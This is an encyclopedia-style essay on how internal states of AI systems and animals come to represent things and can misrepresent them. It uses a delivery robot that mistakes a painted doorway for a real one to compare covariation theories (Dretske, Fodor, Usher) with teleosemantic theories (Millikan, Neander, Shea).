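# Representation in AI systems: covariation, misrepresentation and error the system can detect

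## What does it mean for a machine's internal state to be about something?

In the philosophy of mind, cognitive science and artificial intelligence, a representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something, usually something outside it. A person's belief that a taxi is coming is in their head, but it is about a taxi in the street. Researchers describe machines in the same terms. They say that an array of numbers inside a chess program represents the board, and that a pattern of activation inside a neural network represents a face. Stones and hearts also have causes and effects, but nobody supposes that they are about anything. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) calls the problem of what determines a representation's meaning "the content question". He traces its modern form to Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century and reports that it still has no agreed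 answer.

Much of the argument concerns error, because many philosophers doubt that a state that could never be wrong is about anything. They disagree over what being wrong requires. Covariation theorists hold that a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, or whatever lawfully causes it. Function theorists add that the state must have a function given to it by evolution, learning or design. Others hold that the system must be able, at least sometimes, to detect that the state is wrong. The disagreement matters for machines because a machine can easily contain a state that correlates with something but have no way to detect when that state is wrong.

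### Vehicle, content and target

Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, uses an adding machine to distinguish the thing that represents from what it represents. The machine enters one physical state, then another, and together these cause a third. Under a suitable mapping, the three states correspond to 2, 3 and 5. The physical states are the vehicles, and the numbers are their content. The causal relations hold only among the vehicles, so a technician could explain every movement of the mechanism without mentioning addition. In a modern computer, the vehicle may be a voltage, a stored variable or a pattern of activation across thousands of units.

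On Egan's definition, to have content is to represent things as being a certain way. Things may or may not be that way, so content has correctness conditions. The belief about the taxi is correct if a taxi is coming and incorrect otherwise. The vehicle, considered only as a physical state such as a voltage, has no correctness conditions.

Describing error also requires what Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, calls the target, meaning the thing or situation to which a system applies a representation on a given occasion. His example is a chess program in an endgame. To judge a line of play, the program needs an array that describes the position at the end of that line. It builds an array that describes a different position, which is stalemate, and so it rejects a move as leading to stalemate. The array describes the stalemate position accurately, but the program is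 wrong to use it for another position. The array's content, the stalemate position, does not match its target, the position at the end of the line.

Cummins concludes from this that, in any theory, whatever fixes a representation's content must be independent of whatever fixes its target. If applying an array to a chess position were enough to make the array mean that position, no application could be a mistake. On his account, function determines the target. A chess program might have a variable named CURRENT_POSITION, and the rest of the program treats whatever array is stored there as the present state of the board. The variable's role and the actual board together determine the target, regardless of what the array describes.

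### Borrowed meaning

A cross on a map stands for a church only because a map-maker chose it and a reader has looked at the key. Similarly, three dots in Morse code stand for the letter S because people who already knew the letter agreed on the signal. *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (Bickhard, 1993) uses Morse code as its model of borrowed meaning. The dots carry whatever content the letter already had, and only for people who know the code. Philosophers call this kind of content derived. Original content is content that a state has without borrowing it from a designer, a user or an observer.

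One representation can get its content from another, but eventually there must be something whose content does not come from a further representation. Shea gives an everyday example: the word "cat" is about cats because it makes people think of cats, but explaining those thoughts in the same way would start a regress. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, makes the point with a thermometer. The height of the alcohol depends closely on the temperature, but a reader has to take 3.5 centimetres of alcohol to mean 10 degrees, and the reader's own mental state must not need another reader to give it content. Ryder notes that interpretivists may reject the conclusion that some representations must have content apart from any interpretation, but most of the theories discussed here accept it.

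It is easy to confuse what a machine's state means to people with what it means to the machine, because programmers name the variables and users interpret the displays. Bickhard extends this warning to observers. A physiologist might find that activity in a frog's visual system corresponds to patterns of light, and conclude that the activity encodes those patterns for the frog. The correspondence may be real, and it may help explain how the frog catches flies. But only the physiologist has access to both the light and the neurons, so the correspondence does not settle whether anything in the frog represents the light.

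### Naturalising content, and the test of error

To naturalise content is to explain it by facts that do not presuppose meaning or an interpreter, such as facts about causes, correlations, structure or evolutionary history. In practice, the explanation must avoid words like "means", "refers", "true", "believes" and "intends". Cummins defends this rule on grounds of method rather than ontology. Cognitive science explains thinking by appeal to representations. If philosophers then explain representation by appeal to thinking, the account becomes circular, explaining belief by rationality, rationality by representation, and representation by belief.

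Egan doubts that the project of explaining content by natural relations can succeed as its supporters conceive it. In her view, the internal states that carry content are real and do correlate with the world, but no natural relation singles out one content for a state. Scientists choose among the candidates according to what they want to explain. On this view, what a machine's state is about would depend partly on the interests of the people studying it. Covariation theorists, function theorists and Bickhard all want an account in which content doesn't depend on those interests.

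The standard test of a naturalistic theory is whether it allows misrepresentation, in which a state with a definite content is applied to a target that does not fit it. In *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) lists this among the constraints on which theorists widely agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* also reports that philosophers often regard a capacity for misrepresentation as essential.

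The test is harder to pass than it looks. Martínez describes a toy theory, which nobody has ever held, that says a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a white wall under a hidden red lamp produces the same visual state as a red wall in ordinary light. Both walls cause the state, so on the toy theory its content is "a red wall, or a white wall lit red", and the state is correct in both cases. The state can never be wrong, because anything that causes it becomes part of its content. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

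A theory that fails the test loses more than a few awkward cases. Egan points out that if a theory cannot give a state a definite content, it cannot specify what would make the state wrong, so it cannot account for error. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she quotes Fred Dretske, a leading naturalist, who held that only a system able to get things wrong has anything approaching meaning when it gets them right. Tree rings do not meet that standard. The number of rings in a trunk carries information about the tree's age, but after severe droughts and fires a tree may have fewer rings than years. A forester who counts them will then get the age wrong, but the mistake is the forester's. Martínez observes that nothing in the tree reads the rings, so they represent nothing to anything in the tree.

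### A robot and a painted doorway

An invented example helps distinguish the different demands. A delivery robot in an office building has a camera that feeds a neural network, and one number in that network, D, usually rises when a doorway is ahead. When D is high, the steering routine drives the robot forward as it would through an opening. One corridor has a lifelike doorway painted on a blank wall, and D sometimes rises there too. The robot then drives forward until it touches the wall, and a fixed reflex backs it away. The reflex doesn't change the network or how the steering routine uses D.

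D is the vehicle. Its target is whatever is ahead of the robot at the time, because the steering routine uses D as a guide to what is ahead. If D has any content of its own, it is presumably that there is a doorway ahead. Whether it does is still open, because the engineers may have supplied that content when they labelled the signal.

Someone might make three claims about this robot, each asking more of it than the one before:

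- D covaries with doorways.
- D can be wrong about a doorway.
- The robot can find out that D was wrong.

D covaries with doorways if a doorway is more likely when D is high than it is in general (P(doorway | D high) > P(doorway)). Suppose a doorway lies ahead 5 percent of the time overall and 95 percent of the time when D is high, with the painted doorway accounting for the remaining high-D cases. An engineer can establish these figures by counting. But the same count shows that "a doorway or a picture of one" lies ahead 100 percent of the time when D is high. The figures therefore don't show whether the painted cases are errors or correct responses to a broader category.

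If we say D is wrong at the painted wall, we are therefore claiming more than covariation. We are claiming that D's content is "doorway" and excludes the picture, and we need a theory of content to justify that exclusion. If a theory does justify it, an engineer with a floor plan can easily see the error. She compares the log of D with the plan, finds high values where there is only wall, and marks them as false.

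The robot has nothing equivalent to the floor plan. To detect that D was wrong, it would need an internal process that compares what a high D implies (an open way forward) with what happened (contact with a wall). That process would also have to register the mismatch as a fault in D, in a form that could change how the robot uses D afterwards. None of this requires consciousness. A designer might build such a process around the robot's bump sensor, but in this robot a bump only triggers the reflex. D can therefore be wrong without the robot being able to detect it, and the robot may drive at the wall again the next time it comes down the corridor.

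Philosophers disagree about how to interpret this robot. In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) discuss a similar case, in which a network has learned to judge the age of faces, perhaps just from wrinkles and longer ear lobes, and classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old. In their view, the network has made no mistake from its own perspective, because the wrinkles were there and it indicated them correctly. Following Bickhard, they hold that a state is supposed to indicate something for a system only to the extent that the system can detect erroneous uses of that state. By that standard, the error that the engineer logged at the painted doorway is not an error for the robot. An opponent can answer that a mistake is still a mistake if nobody notices it, and that the floor plan only reveals an error that was already there.

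The disagreement is over whether a system must be able to detect that its states are wrong for those states to have content of their own, or whether that ability only improves the system's behavior, for example by letting a robot learn to stop hitting a wall.

### A weak and a strong sense of "representation"

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from using "representation" in two senses. In machine learning, the word usually has a weak sense and means any internal encoding that carries information a system can use. D is a representation in this sense if it covaries with doorways and the steering routine uses it. The dispute is about the strong sense, in which a representation has content of its own and can therefore be correct or incorrect. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) accept the weak sense, which is useful to engineers. They object when researchers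 gather evidence for representations in the weak sense and draw conclusions that require the strong one.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that AI models converge on similar internal representations as they grow more capable because they all approximate one underlying reality. They gave two models the same inputs and measured how similar each model's activations were for every pair of inputs. These patterns of similarity matched more closely in bigger and better models. Landau and Keren reply that the match may show that the models organise information alike, but leaves open what any particular activation is about and what would make it an error. For example, two delivery robots from different makers could have identical patterns of similarity across corridor scenes and still both drive at a doorway painted on a wall.

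## Can a state's correlation with the world fix what it represents?

A covariation theorist proposes to find out what D represents in the delivery robot by looking at what makes D rise. Neuroscientists often reason this way. Artiga and Sebastián point out in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that many researchers take a neuron in early vision to represent whatever stimulus is most likely to make it respond strongly.

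Many things can cause the same state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists four kinds of unwanted cause for a state that is supposed to mean "dog": a fox at a distance, a dose of LSD or an electrode, the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?", and the retinal pattern through which a real dog always triggers the state. A covariation theorist has to explain, without assuming what the state means, why the dog fixes the content and the other causes don't.

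### Dretske's definition of information

In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Fred Dretske defined information in terms of probability. The Informational Turn's *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske’s Knowledge and the Flow of Information* quotes the definition. In symbols, a signal r carries the information that s is F if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k stands for what the receiver already knows. The signal, together with k, must make the fact certain, and k alone must not be enough to do so. Jaeger (2004) notes that a signal therefore carries information only relative to a given receiver.

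The doorway robot shows how strict this requirement is. Suppose an engineer logs 1,000 of the robot's looks down corridors, with rounder rates than before. A real doorway lies ahead in 100 of them, a painted doorway in 20 and plain wall in 880. D fires (its value goes high) at 90 of the real doorways, 10 of the painted ones and none of the plain walls. A firing therefore raises the probability that a real doorway is ahead from 0.1 to 0.9. Dretske requires a probability of 1, so the firing does not carry the information that a real doorway is ahead. It does carry the information that a real or painted doorway is ahead, because it raises that probability from 0.12 to 1. If the receiver already knows that the robot is on a floor without painted doorways, the same firing also carries the information that a real doorway is ahead.

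In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes argued that Dretske was wrong to require a probability of 1, though he did not think the mistake fatal to the general plan. Artiga and Sebastián add that in nature one state rarely, if ever, makes another certain. A lower threshold also has problems. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober ask why it should be 0.95 rather than 0.949. And whatever the threshold, "a doorway or a painted doorway" meets it whenever "a doorway" does, because every doorway is also a doorway or a painted doorway.

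A requirement of certainty also leaves no room for error, because if D carries the information that a doorway is ahead, then a doorway is ahead. Dretske answered this by separating learning from later use. During learning, a teacher makes sure that the learner meets real dogs in good light, and no foxes or stuffed dogs, until the learner's state responds to dogs. The state keeps that content after training, so when a fox triggers it, the learner falsely believes that a dog is there. Engineers might similarly train the robot's network in a building without painted doorways, where every firing of D guarantees a real doorway. D would still mean "doorway" at the customer's office, so a firing at the painted wall would be an error.

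Jerry Fodor, Dretske's best-known critic on this point, raised two objections in 1984. One is that learning has no clear end. Children mix correct and incorrect uses of a word for a long time, and nobody can say when the incorrect uses start to count as errors. This worries me less for a machine like the robot's network, because the engineer who trains it knows the date she fixed its weights.

The other objection applies to machines as much as to children. Suppose the learner had met a fox the day before training ended. The fox would have triggered the state too, so why say that the learner acquired "dog" rather than "dog or fox"? Likewise, a painted doorway in the training building would have made D fire. Dretske could reply that only the actual training counts, but that training fits both contents equally well, since every doorway in it was also "a doorway or a painted doorway". The teacher's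 intention to teach "dog" would settle the matter, but only by explaining the learner's content through the teacher's. Dretske later put more weight on the function a state acquires through learning.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, does not rely on a learning period. It holds that mistaken uses of a state depend on correct ones, but not the reverse. Bickhard's *Interaction and Representation* explains this with a state, COW, that is supposed to represent cows. Cows cause COW, but on a dark night a horse sometimes does too. Fodor's test for which animal fixes the content is to imagine breaking each causal link in turn.

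- Break the link from cows to COW, so that cows no longer trigger the state. Horses then stop triggering it as well, because a horse only did so by looking like a cow.
- Break the link from horses to COW, for instance by giving the perceiver better night vision. Cows go on triggering the state as before.

The horse link depends on the cow link, but the cow link does not depend on the horse link. COW therefore means "cow", and the horse on the dark night produces an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theory as three conditions. COW means "cow" if:

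1. it is a law that cows cause COW;
2. anything else that actually causes COW does so only in a way that depends asymmetrically on cows causing it;
3. the dependence holds at a given moment, so that breaking the cow link would break the others at once.

Fodor's theory requires the dependence between the two links to hold now, which excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation is not a thought about food. The bell's link to salivation depends on the food's link only because of how it was formed.

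On this theory, the robot's D means "doorway", which is a sensible answer. If the engineers retrain the network so that real doorways no longer make D fire, good pictures of doorways will stop making it fire too. If they instead add a depth sensor that rules out flat surfaces, real doorways will still make D fire but pictures will not.

Direct interventions are harder cases. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that an electrode can trigger a brain state regardless of what cows do. An engineer can likewise write a high value straight into D. That link does not depend on doorways, so it breaks the second condition and D no longer qualifies as having content. A defender can stress the word "actually" to exclude interventions that nobody has made, but D's content would then be at risk as soon as somebody made one.

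Perfect look-alikes cause a different problem. Jadeite and nephrite are distinct minerals, but people once could not tell them apart and called both "jade". For those people, any change that stopped jadeite from triggering a state would also stop nephrite from triggering it, and vice versa. If the robot's camera could never distinguish a certain picture from a doorway, D's links to the picture and to the doorway would likewise depend on each other, so there would be no asymmetry to determine which one D represents.

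Critics also ask what explains the asymmetry, that is, why a horse can cause a particular pattern of brain activity, COW, only because cows can. Explaining it by saying that people mistake horses for cows assumes that COW already means "cow". Appealing to resemblance avoids that assumption, but resemblance alone cannot explain why the dependence runs one way, because a horse in the dark resembles a cow exactly as much as the cow resembles the horse.

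### Comparing rival candidates

Statistical theories need neither certainty nor imagined breaks in causal links. They compare how strongly a state goes with each of several candidates, and the best candidate becomes its content. Usher, in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, bases the comparison on the order of conditional probabilities. Artiga and Sebastián write his theory as two inequalities. For the robot, D represents doorways if

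P(D | doorway) > P(D | t) for every rival thing t that might be ahead, and

P(doorway | D) > P(doorway | E) for every rival state E inside the robot.

The inequality about things ahead excludes painted doorways if real ones trigger D more reliably. The inequality about internal states rules out, as a representation of doorways, a state that responds to openings of every kind, including windows and hatches. A doorway might trigger that state very reliably, but a doorway is more probable given D than given that state. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (Usher, 2004), the theory also requires a causal connection, and error is an ordinary result of noisy categorisation rather than a malfunction.

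The comparison between things ahead is easy to express in bits. For a candidate s, the pointwise mutual information is

log2 [P(D | s) / P(D)],

which measures how far s raises the probability of a firing above its overall level. P(D) is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on P(D | s). Roche and Sober note that information theorists usually reserve "mutual information" for a weighted average of such terms. For the robot, the average covers all four combinations of s present or absent with D firing or silent. The two measures disagree about the robot:

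| Measure | Doorway | Painted doorway | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(s given D) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Average mutual information (bits) | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Pointwise mutual information (bits) | 3.17 | 2.32 | 3.06 |

The average is higher for "either" because it also counts the looks when D doesn't fire. D never fires at a plain wall, so we can predict exactly what it will do if we know that neither kind of doorway is ahead, but not if we know only that there is no real doorway, since there may be a painted one. The result depends on the rates. If D fired at only 2 of the 20 painted doorways, the average would be higher for "doorway", at 0.38 bits against 0.35 for "either".

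On the pointwise measure, "either" (a real or painted doorway) can't score higher than both of the options it combines. D fires at 90 percent of real doorways and 50 percent of painted ones, and its rate for the two together, 83 percent, is a weighted average of those figures. "Doorway" therefore scores highest, and the ten firings at painted doorways count as errors. This calculation doesn't depend on a function or on whether the robot could notice the mistake.

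This matters for an argument Bickhard makes against covariation theories. He argues that if the correspondence that makes a state a representation exists, the representation exists and is correct, and if it does not, there is no representation to be incorrect. The dilemma works against a correspondence that has to hold on every occasion, such as one that requires certainty. Usher's correspondence is a relation across many occasions, so a single firing can go against it. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) observe in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that even a theory that requires only a positive correlation between a belief and its content allows misrepresentation. For the robot, though, that weaker requirement would not select one content, because D correlates positively with doorways, with painted doorways and with the two together.

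Errors can even outnumber correct uses, as in Usher's example of a vulnerable animal whose danger signal mostly produces false alarms. Suppose the office hangs 400 pictures of doorways, and D fires at 120 of them and at 90 of the 100 real doorways. More than half of all firings are false. But D still fires at 90 percent of real doorways and only 30 percent of pictures, so its content on this measure is still "doorway".

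### When the measure picks the wrong content

A small change to the original rates gives a much worse result. Suppose the artist exaggerates the frame and the shadows, so that D fires at 19 of the 20 painted doorways and still fires at 90 of the 100 real ones. The pointwise scores are now 3.12 bits for "painted doorway", 3.06 for "either" and 3.05 for "doorway". On this measure D means "painted doorway", and 90 of its 109 firings, those at real doorways, are mistakes. That seems wrong for a signal that the robot uses to find its way through openings.

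Artiga and Sebastián describe a natural case with the same structure. The dronefly *Eristalis tenax* is harmless but looks like a honeybee, so predators that avoid bees avoid it too. As mimics become common, looking like a bee protects bees less well, and bees may evolve to look less like typical bees. A predator's "bee" state could then respond more reliably to droneflies than to bees. Under Usher's inequality, the state would not represent bees. But if it represents droneflies, it is hard to explain why the predator avoids harmless prey.

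Robert Rupert, who holds a related theory, seems at one point willing to accept such verdicts. A covariation theorist might instead say that the state represents anything that looks like a bee. Artiga and Sebastián answer that this might suit simple predators, but people can think about bees, not just things that look like bees, even where most of the insects they call bees are droneflies. They also object that content would depend on how common bees are, so that killing some bees could change it. This objection is weaker against the inequality about things ahead because, as the 400 pictures show, making real doorways relatively rare need not change how reliably each kind of thing triggers D.

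The pointwise measure also gives higher scores to candidates that are too narrow. Suppose 80 of the 100 real doorways are in good light, where D always fires, and 20 are in dim light, where it fires half the time. "Doorway in good light" then scores 3.32 bits, more than the 3.17 for "doorway". A theorist can avoid this by restricting the list of candidates. Rupert considers only natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances, but doorways are not obviously a natural kind. Usher compares a kind with the other kinds that the network knows. If knowing a kind means already representing it, the theory assumes some of the content it is supposed to explain.

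Choosing a single winner also causes problems. The inequality about internal states allows only one state to represent doorways, so if the robot had two cameras, each with its own doorway signal, the slightly less reliable signal would not mean "doorway" at all. Engineered and evolved systems both have duplicates of this kind for safety. Rupert suggests allowing more than one content when the top scores are roughly equal. Artiga and Sebastián reply that near-equal scores don't distinguish a state that has two contents from a state that has one and is often wrong.

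### Every link in the causal chain

Even if a theory can rule out look-alikes, a state still correlates with every link in the causal chain behind it. A doorway reflects light, the light forms an image in the robot's camera, and the image drives the network. Suppose a certain kind of image occurs in exactly the 100 looks at which D fires. That kind of image scores 3.32 bits, against 3.17 for "doorway". The measure that excluded the painted doorway then implies that D represents an image inside the camera, so D makes no error when it fires at the painted doorway, which produces that kind of image. Bickhard lists "too many correspondences" among the standing problems of covariation theories, and Landau and Keren raise the same problem for machine learning.

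The problem also arises for asymmetric dependence. If cows produced only one kind of retinal pattern, COW would mean the pattern. Cows would stop triggering COW if the pattern stopped triggering it, but the pattern would still trigger COW if cows changed their appearance. The cow link would therefore depend on the pattern link, but not the reverse. In reality cows produce many patterns, sounds and smells, and none of these is indispensable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this only replaces one problem with another, since there may then be no single link on which all the others depend, and so no content on Fodor's conditions.

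Roche and Sober tested how general the difficulty is. They took eight basic theories that fix content by probabilities alone, and 240 combinations of them, and gave each theory two tests, one with a disjunction and one with a causal chain. A theory passed a test if it gave the right content on at least one possible assignment of probabilities. Some theories passed the first test and others passed the second, but none passed both. The proofs for the causal chain rely on nearer causes screening off more distant ones. Once the image is fixed, what lies in the corridor makes no further difference to D.

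The one basic theory that passed the chain test chooses the candidate with the highest P(s | D). Suppose doorways produce ten different images, and that "doorway" has a probability of 0.9 given a firing while each image has a probability of 0.1. The theory then chooses "doorway" over any single image. But "one of these ten images" has a probability of 1, so the disjunction problem returns. Roche and Sober found an unusual measure, built from squared probabilities, that passes both tests, but it fails a slightly stronger version of the disjunction test. They regard the approach as unfinished rather than refuted, which seems fair because their result covers only particular formulas.

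A covariation theorist can also add a condition that is not purely probabilistic. Peter Schulte proposed in 2018 that perceptual states represent distant things when a constancy mechanism produces them. Such a mechanism gives a stable output while the sensory input varies. A robot that recognised a doorway from many angles and distances would have something like a constancy mechanism. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that the core of Schulte's proposal is a restricted version of one Dretske made in 1986, with no argument for the restriction. It also objects that a further condition, added to deal with a disjunction problem, is ad hoc.

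Chris Eliasmith, who holds a statistical theory close to Usher's, instead excludes any candidate that an internal computation links to the state. This would rule out earlier stages of the robot's own network. Artiga and Sebastián reply that it fails to exclude external intermediaries such as light, and wrongly rules out cases where one brain state represents another. They also suspect the proposal is circular, because many philosophers define computation in terms of representations. They suggest appealing to function. But they add that if function determines that the state represents the doorway rather than the better-correlated image, it is no longer obvious what the correlation contributes.

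### The poison molecule

Bickhard's counterexample is activity in a cell that satisfies a covariation theory but, in his view, represents nothing to the cell. A transmitter molecule docks on a receptor in the cell's surface and sets off the activity. The activity covaries with whatever released the transmitter, and evolution has shaped the cell to respond in this way. A poison molecule that mimics the transmitter can dock on the same receptor and set off the same activity. It can do so only because the transmitter can, and the transmitter's effect does not depend on the poison, so the case has the same structure as the cow and the horse. But Bickhard holds that the poison disrupts a function and produces no false representation.

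In the poison molecule case, Fodor's conditions for content hold but the content seems to be missing. This is a problem even if he claims only that the conditions are sufficient. That weaker claim does help with thoughts about numbers or unicorns, which may get their content in some other way.

A covariation theorist could reply that the poison may bind to the receptor at different points from the transmitter, so that some change to the receptor would block the transmitter but not the poison. This might solve the problem for a particular poison, but a close enough mimic of the transmitter would raise it again. Another reply is to accept that the cell has a very simple representation of the transmitter, which the poison makes false. Bickhard's verdict rests largely on the intuition that cells do not represent, and someone who already attributes representations to single neurons may not share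 that intuition.

The most promising reply is to narrow the theory's purpose. Artiga and Sebastián distinguish the question of why a state represents one thing rather than another from the question of why it represents anything at all. Asymmetric dependence could answer the first question for states already known to be representations, and the theory would not apply to the cell's activity. The theorist then needs a separate account of which states are representations. Correlation cannot provide one, because almost everything with causes and effects carries information about something. For the delivery robot, the engineer could at best use the log to show that D means "doorway" if it means anything.

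## Does giving a state a function explain how it can be wrong?

A damaged kidney that no longer filters blood still has the function of filtering it, and it fails at that function whether or not anyone notices. Teleosemantic theories explain false representations in the same way. They hold that a state represents something because it has a function, such as indicating that thing or guiding behavior to suit it, and a state can have a function without performing it. According to *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most supporters of these theories define an item's function by its history, as whatever earlier items of its type did that led natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, to preserve the type.

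Giving D a function corrects the odd result from the pointwise measure, under which the delivery robot's D came to mean "painted doorway" once the artist exaggerated the pictures. Suppose trial and error shaped how the steering routine uses D. Training preserved the link between D and the motors because driving forward when D was high took the robot through real doorways and never through a picture. D's function therefore concerns real doorways, and its firings at pictures are errors, even if the pictures cause them reliably.

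### What the frog's signal means

In *A Tale of Two Froggies*, Allen remarks that philosophers interested in misrepresentation have turned to the frog. A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things with an internal signal that makes the frog dart out its tongue. Usually the frog catches an insect, but sometimes the thing is a shadow and the frog catches nothing.

Ruth Millikan's theory, published in 1984, starts from the part of the animal that uses the signal. In the frog this is the mechanism that moves the tongue, and its function is to supply food. Millikan asks how the signal had to match the world on the past occasions when such mechanisms supplied food and so helped frogs survive. There had to be food in front of the frog. The signal therefore means "there is frog food here", and it is false when a shadow triggers it. Millikan also has an answer to the problem of the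 causal chain. The signal does not mean "there is a certain image on the retina", because retinal images do not feed frogs.

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, states the idea in general form. Suppose a system responds to a state R with behavior B, and the system's purpose is to achieve E. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures B achieves E. For the frog, B is the snap, E is getting food and C is food being within reach.

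On this account, a state keeps its meaning however often it is false. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. Papineau imagines that clouds and aeroplanes set off most eagle calls. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up only helps a monkey when there is an eagle. A state can also be false when the action it causes succeeds by luck. If a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way, it gets water, but its belief about the stream was still false.

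Karen Neander starts instead from the part of the animal that produces the signal. On her theory, a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to, and a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. No frog's visual system has ever been sensitive to nutritional value, so natural selection cannot have favoured frogs for that sensitivity. It favoured frogs that responded to small, dark, moving things, because those things were often food. The signal therefore means something like "there is a small, dark, moving thing here", and it is correct when a small moving shadow triggers it, even though the frog gets nothing to eat. The signal is false when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs, as such frogs may do.

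Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down into mud with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. In 1986 Dretske pointed out that whether the magnets misrepresent anything in this case depends on their function. They do if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacteria's history seems to fit either function.

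His 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* emphasizes individual learning. An internal state C indicates a condition F, and a movement M succeeds only when F holds. Rewards strengthen the link from C to M, and C acquires the function of indicating F. If C later occurs without F, it misrepresents. The frog's snap is mostly inborn, so on this account its signal lacks the kind of content that could explain the snap. But if a frog had learned to snap in a pond where every small, dark, moving thing was an edible insect, its signal would mean that an edible insect was there. In a pond with shadows, that signal would sometimes be false.

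Appealing to rewards also helps with Fodor's objection that training without foxes fits "dog or fox" as well as "dog". A picture of a doorway would have made D fire during training, but only an opening could have let the robot through and so produced the success that strengthened the link.

In his 2018 theory, Shea looks for outcomes that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant barely qualifies if it closes its flowers in response to changes in both temperature and light, and does not qualify if it responds only to temperature. Some process must also have stabilised the outcome. Natural selection and learning from feedback both count, so training might give functions to states in a language model. An outcome can also become stable by helping the organism to persist. The review *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas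 Shea* gives the example of earthworms, which churn the soil and so make it more suitable for themselves.

Shea calls the resulting functions task functions. Internal states get their content from the relations to the world, such as correlations, that the system exploits to perform these functions. In a reply to critics, Shea writes that task functions pick out which outputs count as successes, and that correct representation explains those successes. For the frog, success is catching food, so the signal's content should be close to Millikan's "there is frog food here".

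For Millikan and Shea, then, the snap at the shadow is an error even if the frog does not register it as one. The signal is false because such signals helped earlier frogs to get food, and there is no food now. Neither fact has to affect the frog in a way that marks the signal as false. Even if the frog registers that its mouth is empty, it may respond the same way to the next shadow. Neander does not count the snap at the shadow as an error, but she does count the brain-damaged frog's snap at its own leg as one, and that frog does not have to recognise its mistake either.

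### Which function fixes the content?

The choice between Millikan's theory and Neander's also affects the robot. If D's function is to respond to a visible pattern, D is correct when it fires at a sufficiently lifelike painted doorway, because the painting has that pattern. If D's content depends on what made driving forward succeed, D is wrong when it fires there. Saying that D has a function therefore doesn't settle whether it is wrong until we know which function fixes its content.

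Paul Pietroski challenges Millikan's answer with a story. In it, creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that responds to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf around. Pietroski finds this implausible, because a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. On Neander's theory, B means "red". Millikan accepts that B means there are no snorf around, and replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it. She argues that a tortoise can represent a plant as food even though it cannot see that the plant is nutritious.

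Critics also say that Millikan's theory assigns contents that are too specific. A frog doesn't benefit from an infected fly, or from a healthy fly with a crow beside it, so the theory seems to imply that the frog's signal means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system would need the function of producing signals that matched this condition, which it could have only if the light reaching the eye carried information about infections and crows. This seems to rule out the unwanted contents, but it makes her theory depend partly on what the visual system can detect, which was Neander's starting point.

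### A lion with no ancestors

Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, objects to deriving functions from history. He borrows an example from Millikan in which a lion suddenly comes into existence, identical molecule for molecule to a lion in the zoo. On a historical theory, the zoo lion's heart has a function because its ancestors' hearts pumped blood. The new lion has no ancestors, so its heart has no function, even though it pumps in the same way. Bickhard concludes that having such a function makes no causal difference to what an organism does. If content depends on functions of this kind, it makes no causal difference either.

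Donald Davidson's Swampman example, from 1987, illustrates the same difficulty for thought. A chance collision of particles produces an exact replica of Davidson, which talks to his friends just as he did. On a historical theory, nothing the replica says or thinks is about anything. In a machine version, random memory faults in a second robot happen to produce a perfect copy of the trained robot's network. Both robots drive at the painted doorway, but on the theory only the trained robot's D is wrong about it.

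Function theorists have answered in several ways:

- Millikan and Neander hold that the intuition that Swampman has thoughts is mistaken. In 1700 people could easily imagine water that was not H2O, but the nature of water made it impossible. Content might similarly have a hidden nature, in this case a historical one. Biology already has historical kinds, such as offspring. An exact replica of a lion cub is not the lioness's offspring, though no examination of its body would reveal this.
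- Papineau allows that Swampman might have thoughts, but argues that this does not matter because teleosemantics is a theory of what content is in the actual world. Peter Schulte objects that a theory meant to reduce content to something else cannot admit even the possibility of content without it.
- Bence Nanay and Gualtiero Piccinini make functions depend much less on the past. For Nanay, roughly, a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's states could then have functions at once, though critics have attacked this theory of function on other grounds.
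- Shea accepts that a swamp creature has no task functions at the moment it appears. It can acquire them as it learns and survives, so the gap need not last.

These replies concern whether Swampman has content. Dretske's 1988 book responds to the objection that content fixed by history plays no part in causing behavior. He distinguishes a triggering cause, which sets off a movement now, from a structuring cause, which explains why that trigger leads to that movement. When a room cools, the drop in temperature triggers the thermostat to switch on the furnace. The structuring cause is the electrician's wiring, which explains why the thermostat switches on the furnace and not the lights. In an animal that has learned a response, an internal state C triggers a movement M, and C came to trigger M because it indicated a condition F.

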